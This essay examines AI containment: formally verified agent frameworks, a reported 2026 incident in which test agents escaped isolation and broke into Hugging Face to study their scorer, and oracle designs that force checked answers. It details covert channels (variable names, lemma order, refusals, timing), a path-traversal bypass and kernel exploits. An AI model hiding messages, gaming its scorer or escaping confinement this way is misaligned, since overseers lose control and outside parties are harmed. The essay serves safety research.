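An encrypted AI can't book a flight or repair a program, because its answer has no effect until someone decrypts it. AI agents act as they run, through an ordinary program called an agentic framework that carries out each action the model outputs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving that this framework is safe whatever the model outputs. The paper compares it to a reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

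The proof models the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted types at any time. Verification researchers call such a return value a "havoc" value. The procedure corresponds to the arbitrary prover $A'$ in the definition of soundness, so the proof requires no assumptions about the AI's training, goals or intelligence.

Write $s$ for the framework's state before an action, $a$ for the action, $e$ for the effect that the framework produces, and $s'$ for the state afterwards. The policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ that says which effects are allowed. The theorem is that for every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and every way the framework could respond,

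$$\Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \quad \text{for every } i \ge 0.$$

Proving this directly for a real program would be laborious, so the proof goes through a simplified model:

1. In the model, every step obeys the policy, whatever the AI asks for.
2. The program and the model start in matching states.
3. Whenever their states match and the program responds to an action, the model can respond to the same action with a matching effect, and their new states match too.
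4. If a step in the model obeys the policy, the matching step in the program does too.

By repeating the third step, we can match any run of the program, however long, with a run of the model. Every step of the model's run is safe, so every step of the program's run is safe too.

Moon and Varshney checked the proof in Dafny and applied it to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. If the limit is 20 steps and the agent requests another tool call after using them all, the framework produces an event with no effect, which corresponds to a step in the model where nothing happens. Dafny compiles the verified program into Python.

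Language models wrote the formal policy, model and proof. To stop them from writing a policy that merely describes whatever the program does, Moon and Varshney hid the program from the language model while it wrote the safety property. They also checked that deliberately damaged proofs failed. One fault still got through in a comparison run where the language model could see the program. The agent read documents from an approved list, but the formal template had entries only for files and tools. The language model left the list of tool calls empty, so "every tool call is approved" was true only because there were no calls to check. When the program was hidden, the language model recorded each document as a tool call, so the condition covered them.

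The policy can also miss cases because of its condition on files, which as published requires each path to start with the name of the chosen folder. If this is a plain comparison of text, the "../" trick described earlier passes the check, because "/work/../private/keys" starts with "/work". The program would need to simplify paths before comparing them.

### Effect exclusivity

The theorem concerns events inside the framework's formal model. Applying it to the world requires a further condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Every effect the agent can have on the outside must pass through the verified interface and appear in the model as an event. They state as a corollary that if this condition holds, every externally visible effect obeys the policy. Effect exclusivity is the message-only assumption adapted to an agent, with permitted actions in place of messages.

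| What the user has to trust | What could happen if it is faulty |
|---|---|
| The policy | The framework allows a harmful action |
| The rules for matching the program with the model | The proof covers the wrong events |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | Dafny accepts a false proof or produces the wrong Python code |
| The code that turns the AI's text into an action | Hostile text changes the program that reads it |
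| Effect exclusivity | The AI acts by a route that the proof doesn't cover |

The AI is not on this list, which is a real gain. But effect exclusivity depends on the Python system that runs the framework, the operating system and the hardware. If an approved tool runs code that exploits a flaw in the operating system, that code can send data over the network without going through the framework. Moon and Varshney mention one such flaw, Copy Fail, which let ordinary programs take full control of Linux machines and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026. They recommend a sandbox underneath the framework to limit the damage, but Copy Fail was in the Linux kernel, which many sandboxes rely on.

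A host could run the framework on a verified kernel such as seL4. The assumption would then move down again, to the compiler, the startup code, the processor and its timing. Each proof replaces trust in one layer with trust in the layers beneath it, and the last assumption is about a physical device, which only inspection and testing can support. Moving the assumption down is still worthwhile, because a processor changes less often than an agent's software and many more people examine it.

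Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, since it depends only on fixed code. That is true of the theorem. Whether effect exclusivity holds also depends only on the code and the machine, but the consequences of a gap depend on how capable the agent is. A strong agent might find in an afternoon a flaw like Copy Fail that a weak one might never find.

The guarantee also depends on how much the tools can do. If the framework offers a tool that runs any command, approving that tool approves everything a command can do, and the proof guarantees very little. The proof also does not cover how the agent's words affect people, so the agent could use an approved e-mail tool to send a lie.

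### What happened in July 2026

Confinement has already failed in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, that about 700 agents took part. They belonged to a group of about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

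The fifth condition, that producing the message has no other effect, failed here. The agents broke into an outside company when they were supposed to be producing answers for a test. No check on those answers could have prevented the break-in.

The motive matters here because the scorer served as the verifier. A prover gains nothing by studying a sound verifier. Lean's kernel is public, and the definition of an interactive proof lets the prover know the verifier's whole program, except for its future random choices. But if a scorer sometimes accepts wrong answers, an agent that understands it can aim for those answers. Keeping such a scorer secret is a weak defence if the agents can reach other computers and have a reason to look for it.

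An agent that can reach the scorer may also be able to change it, and then acceptance by even a well-designed checker proves nothing. The user can copy a written proof to a clean machine, with a fresh copy of the statement and the checker, and check it again. An interactive proof has to be rerun from the start, because its transcript is not evidence for anyone who doubts that the verifier kept its random bits secret. Neither remedy undoes a break-in by the agent on another system.

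One incident doesn't show how often this would happen. These agents had been told to attack software as part of a hacking test, and a model set to prove theorems might behave differently. METR also relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to read the records. But the isolation failed for hundreds of agents at once, at a company with strong reasons to get it right.

### Design choices and physics

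An offline prover that only writes text differs from those agents mostly because of choices that its developers make.

| Route to the outside | Where the problem comes from | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, files, payments and other tools | Design | Not providing them |
| Memory kept from one task to the next | Design | Starting every task from the same saved state |
| A machine shared with the verifier | Design | Separate machines, with a one-way transfer of the answer |
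| The time an answer takes | Mostly design | Releasing every answer at a fixed time |
| Heat, power use and radio emissions | Physics | Shielding reduces them, and encryption removes their meaning |
| The answer itself | Unavoidable, since the answer is the purpose | A strict format and a checker can narrow it |

Some of these choices, such as timing, are easy to remove. If an answer may arrive at any second within a minute, the prover has 60 options and can send almost six extra bits. If the operator always releases answers on the hour, the prover can use timing to signal only whether there is an answer.

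The physical channels are real, but an offline language model would have difficulty using them. Lampson's service was an arbitrary program that could open files and vary how much computation it did. A language model without tools carries out much the same multiplications for each token whatever the text is about, so it has far less control over the hardware. The model also needs a receiver. The owner of Lampson's service had another program on the same computer, but a model in a shielded room with no network can signal only to a person or device listening nearby.

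Physics therefore accounts for a small part of the gap at present, though it would matter more for a system much better than people at exploiting hardware. The design choices are hard because tools make AI systems useful. Even a model that only proves theorems does better if it can test its drafts in Lean, and building a Lean file runs code that the model has written. Developers can send the draft to a disposable machine and return only a short error message, much as Comparator uses a sandbox and passes on only plain data. They would have to do the same for every tool, and during training and testing as well as after release, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time.

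## What useful work can be had from an AI that may only send checked answers?

Suppose an AI runs offline on its own machine, and its only route to the outside is a message sent to a checker. How useful the AI can be then depends on how much of that message the operator releases.

### A single bit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the strictest version, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the usual list of axioms for mathematics, and an oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a proof of it to a checker. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys it.

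Yudkowsky thinks an AI that may only send checked answers might be safe, but he calls it useless for his purpose, which is protecting the world from other dangerous AI systems. He accepts that it would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. MIRI's own field would be perhaps a month ahead, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorem they want. If the AI could suggest theorems too, it would gain many ways to influence how people design the next AI.

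His verdict is convincing when people lack what they are looking for. If the theorem is "some machine meets this specification", they learn from a 1 that the machine exists but not how to build it. But one bit is enough when they already have the object and want to know whether it is sound. The seL4 team, for example, had a kernel and wanted to know whether its code was correct. The team could have submitted the theorem "this code meets this specification" to a provability oracle and learned from a 1 that it was, though it would still have had to write the specification.

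A 0, like any rejection, shows only that no valid proof arrived.

Destroying the proof also removes a safeguard. In the Collatz case, people found the kernel bug by examining the false proof. Here a false proof that exploited such a bug would produce a 1 and then be destroyed. The operator could first check the proof with several independent kernels, though one of the September proofs passed two kernels. It might be better to lock the proof away unread, so that newer kernels can check it later.

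### Extracting a whole answer

Someone who asks for a design wants to receive the design itself. If the AI may send any correct answer, it can use its choice among them to convey another message. Christiano, who proposed the encrypted box, warned in another 2010 post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, that a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might contain an encoded threat.

A proof can carry a hidden message. Lean's kernel ignores the names of variables inside a proof, so an AI that picks 100 names from a list of 1,000 words can send 997 bits, or about 124 characters. Software can remove that message by renaming the variables before anyone reads the proof. But if the proof contains 20 lemmas that don't depend on one another, the AI can still send 61 bits by choosing among their 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

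Christiano's remedy is to ask a series of yes/no questions that lead to one particular answer. The operator asks for the shortest correct answer and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in alphabetical order. Take the number 8633 again, and suppose that people want a divisor other than 1 and 8633, written in binary. There are two, 89 (1011001) and 97 (1100001), and both have seven digits. The rule picks 89:

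| Question | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a divisor with at most 4 digits? | No | 5 to 8 digits |
| At most 6 digits? | No | 7 or 8 digits |
| At most 7 digits? | Yes | 64 to 127 |
| Is there one from 64 to 95? | Yes | 64 to 95 |
| From 64 to 79? | No | 80 to 95 |
| From 80 to 87? | No | 88 to 95 |
| From 88 to 91? | Yes | 88 to 91 |
| Is there one among 88 and 89? | Yes | 88 or 89 |
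| Is 88 a divisor? | No | 89 |

In Christiano's version, the AI backs up a "yes" by showing the checker a divisor, which the checker doesn't pass on. A "no" means only that the AI didn't show one. An AI that prefers 97 can therefore show nothing at the fourth question, so that the search moves to the numbers from 96 to 127 and ends at 97. If there were a million correct answers, the AI could steer the search to any of them by showing nothing whenever a "yes" would lead elsewhere.

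Christiano hoped to prevent this with rewards. He imagined that an owner would create a new AI for each question, then free it if it produced a proof and destroy it if it didn't. He assumed each AI would care more about its own fate than about anything a later AI might achieve. Commenters objected that AIs able to predict one another might coordinate without communicating, and that some might sacrifice themselves so that a dangerous answer got through. Christiano later added a note that the scheme doesn't work at all.

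A 2022 proposal on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, replaces the rewards with proofs. The AI has to prove every "no" as well. A "no" may have no short certificate, as with the map that nobody can colour, but an interactive proof can establish it. The AI then can't deny that there is a divisor from 64 to 95, so the search has to end at 89.

If a certificate has at most 128 bits, finding it takes at most 135 questions. The first 7 determine the shortest certificate's length among the 128 possibilities, and at most 128 more determine its bits one at a time.

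### What a forced answer costs the prover

Complexity theorists have studied proofs that leave the prover no choice among correct answers. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2018) describes protocols in which, with high probability, a dishonest prover cannot make the verifier accept a different solution from the one an honest prover would give. One of these protocols finds a matching between two isomorphic graphs. Two rows of four points, for example, can be matched in two ways, so a prover free to choose between them could send one bit. The protocol removes that choice, and it needs only a fixed number of rounds however large the graphs are.

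They also show that protocols with a fixed number of rounds are unlikely to exist for the hardest problems in NP, so forcing the answer to such a problem probably takes a number of rounds that grows with the problem's size.

The prover's workload is a bigger obstacle. To prove with ordinary sum-check that no 128-bit certificate exists, the prover adds up a term for each of about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ candidates, which would take ten trillion years at a billion billion terms a second. An AI might find a certificate in an hour and still be unable to prove that no other certificate comes before it. The 2022 proposal leaves open how much work the proofs would add. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) keeps the prover's work within polynomial time, but only for problems already solvable in polynomial time.

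For some problems, a checker can easily rule out other answers. If it receives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8633, it can quickly test that both are prime, which shows that 8633 has no other prime factors, and then output the smaller one. Christiano doubted that mathematical proofs would allow a similar check. He thought a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann Hypothesis in a century, but very much doubted they could prove that their proof was the shortest. He therefore asked only for the shortest proof the AI could find, but an AI can lie about what it can find.

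### Refusal and timing

The operator cannot force the AI to answer. If a run of 135 questions ends at the first refusal, the AI can stop at any question or finish, so there are at most 136 outcomes, and its choice among them can convey about 7 bits. If the operator instead asked 135 unrelated questions and continued after each refusal, the AI could send 135 bits by choosing which ones to refuse.

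An operator can reduce the 7 bits to one by letting software ask all the questions and release only the finished certificate or the word "failed". That one bit still matters if people act on it. For example, if a laboratory will turn to reactor design B unless it gets a proof that design A is stable, the AI can choose B by refusing to provide the proof.

The author of the 2022 proposal considers this a potentially fatal obstacle, since an AI could withhold answers until people drift into a plan that suits it. The proposal suggests two limits:

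- The operator runs different AIs on questions of varying difficulty, and stops using or modifies any that seem to be holding back. This works only as well as people can judge how hard a question is.
- The operator decides beforehand what to ask after each possible refusal. The AI can then only select among plans that people have already accepted. But people have to be able to write the whole plan themselves, without learning anything from the answers along the way.

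Asking fewer questions also gives the AI fewer places to stop. Christiano describes a method that adds random conditions, each of which rules out half of all candidate answers. If a theorem has about 1,000 valid proofs, ten such conditions leave roughly one. The operator finds the right length and number of conditions by binary search, then releases the whole surviving proof. Christiano estimates that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion symbols long. The AI can send about 6 bits by choosing which of 80 questions to stop at, compared with 40 bits if there were a question for each symbol.

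But the random conditions create a new danger if the operator draws new ones after each refusal, because the AI can keep refusing until the conditions produce a proof that suits its purposes. In a thousand attempts, it could expect to get a proof with a feature that only one in a thousand proofs has. The operator should keep the original conditions for every retry.

An AI can leak far more through the timing of its answers than through refusals. An answer that may arrive at any second within a minute can carry almost 6 bits, so 135 answers could carry about 800 bits. Christiano's checker accepts proofs for the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes, so 135 questions take 22.5 hours. The 2022 proposal similarly treats a late answer as a refusal.

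### Questions with no formal statement

All of this requires questions whose answers a program can check. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered machine-checkable proofs as a defence against the danger that a language model asked for superhuman work might predict what a hostile superintelligence would write. They thought the defence unlikely to work, because people know how to verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI, and because checkers are likely to have vulnerabilities, especially if a person ever sees the output.

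Forced answers help with the second objection, since a reader sees only what the question already determined, but they don't help with the first. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains which claims a verifier can settle. (In logic, one example can refute a $\Pi_1$ claim, and one example can confirm a $\Sigma_1$ claim.) A verifier can settle whether a proof is valid or whether a program returns the required output, but not whether a drug works in 70 percent of patients, because that depends on the patients and not on any definition.

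The 2022 proposal is to try to get round this by writing a mathematical specification for, say, a molecular machine, since chemistry follows mathematical laws. Its author doesn't know whether anyone could write such a specification, and Dickson's objections to modelling biology apply here too.

Checked answers could be more widely useful in calculation. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) treats computer algebra systems, which engineers and physicists use to solve equations, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These systems make mistakes. One that simplifies $(x^2-2x+1)/(x-1)=0$ to $x-1=0$ before solving it will answer 1, although the fraction is undefined at $x=1$. The usual formula for the integral of $x^n$, $x^{n+1}/(n+1)$, divides by zero when $n=-1$, where the right answer is the natural logarithm of $x$.

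Sarma and Hay worry that a more general AI could exploit such errors to manipulate its user. They recommend connecting algebra systems to proof assistants. In one existing design, the proof assistant proves each simplification correct, so nobody has to trust the algebra. But someone would have to redo the hundreds of person-years of work in today's algebra systems. A proof also wouldn't show whether the engineer had chosen the right equation for the bridge.

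### Checking an answer against events

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two designs for answering questions about the world without formal proof. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could send would lead to its escape.

The counterfactual oracle is an AI that makes predictions. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the prediction from everyone, waits for the event, and rewards the AI for accuracy. The rest of the time people read the prediction, but the AI has already shut down with a reward of zero. An AI that cares only about its reward therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers. In a small experiment, a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions, but not when investors and customers saw them, because the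 predictions then changed the profits.

Their low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list that people consider safe. Suppose a funder lists 32 research projects and asks which is most promising. The funder can pay for both the AI's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turns out. Nobody has to define beforehand what makes a project good.

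A choice among 32 projects conveys only 5 bits. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10, and the operator might get 5 from each of two AIs, but two harmless halves could combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is to verify each part before asking for the next. The proved yes/no questions satisfy this rule automatically, but half of a research recommendation may be impossible to judge on its own.

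Unlike a proof, these designs depend on the AI's motives. The AI has to care only about the reward for its current answer, and the scoring system has to be beyond its reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their scorer worked.

### Correct answers that do harm

RSA, a widely used encryption system, publishes the product of two secret primes. If somebody's public key contained 8633, anyone who learned the divisor 89 could read their messages. An AI asked for a divisor would do harm by answering 89, even though the answer is correct and the AI had no choice about it. No checker can prevent this, because the harm comes from the question. The 2022 proposal lists breaking cryptographic systems and finding software vulnerabilities among the things its oracle could clearly do.

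Designs are harder to judge, since the harm may come from something nobody thought to ask about. Christiano mentions the possibility that almost every cure for cancer that meets the stated conditions would also wipe out humanity. Forcing the answer with a fixed rule helps when harmful designs are rare. If one valid design in a million has a dangerous flaw, a hostile AI that is free to choose will send that one, while a fixed rule will pick it about one time in a million, as long as the rule is unrelated to the flaw.

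Asking for the shortest design can violate that condition. Suppose the specification for an infusion pump requires it to deliver the dose the nurse enters but sets no maximum. The shortest program that meets the specification will have no maximum, because checking the dose against one takes extra code. Christiano's random conditions don't favour short programs, but they will still return a program without a maximum as often as such programs occur among the valid ones.

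The 2022 proposal makes a similar point about using the oracle to find better learning algorithms. The oracle wouldn't have chosen the algorithm maliciously, but the algorithm could still be unsafe for ordinary reasons.

### How people used checked AI work in 2026

None of the 2026 projects that produced proofs with AI used forced answers. If they confined the prover at all, they did so to protect the verdict, and they released the whole proof.

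*OEIS Open* (2026) set language-model agents to prove conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Each agent worked in an isolated container with its own copy of Lean. The agent could have tampered with that copy, but only the text of its proof left the container. A clean copy of Lean in another container compiled the proof, and a checker called SafeVerify compared it with the original statement and ran every declaration through a fresh kernel. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, in which software discards whatever statement the model writes, attaches the model's proof to the dataset's statement, and rejects proofs that contain placeholders such as `sorry`.

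These projects avoid the problem of producing formal statements by choosing tasks that already have them, but those statements can still be wrong. In *OEIS Open*, a second check confirmed every proof that SafeVerify had accepted except those for five conjectures, whose Lean versions had an unusual defect.

The operators also accept that a proof may carry other information. Mathematicians want to read the argument and reuse its lemmas, a benefit that Yudkowsky's oracle gives up. If the AI had just one free yes/no choice in each line of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof could hide 1.6 megabytes of data, compared with 7 bits for a forced 128-bit answer. They accept refusals too. When OpenAI released 722 papers by its model, readers could not tell whether the model had failed on other problems or held back.

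This trade seems reasonable for mathematics at present. A hidden message has no effect unless a reader acts on it, and people are unlikely to decode one from the order of lemmas. It is more likely that another AI system will read the file and follow an instruction left in a comment. A publisher can remove much of this danger by releasing an exported proof without comments or the original names, though this makes the proof harder for people to read.

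Software is different, because a program acts as soon as someone runs it. People who use lean-zip run code that AI agents wrote. Its main theorem covers whether the program compresses and restores files correctly, but doesn't limit what else the program may do. An operator who suspected the agents were hostile would have to add such limits to the specification, or run the program in a sandbox like the one the agents worked in.
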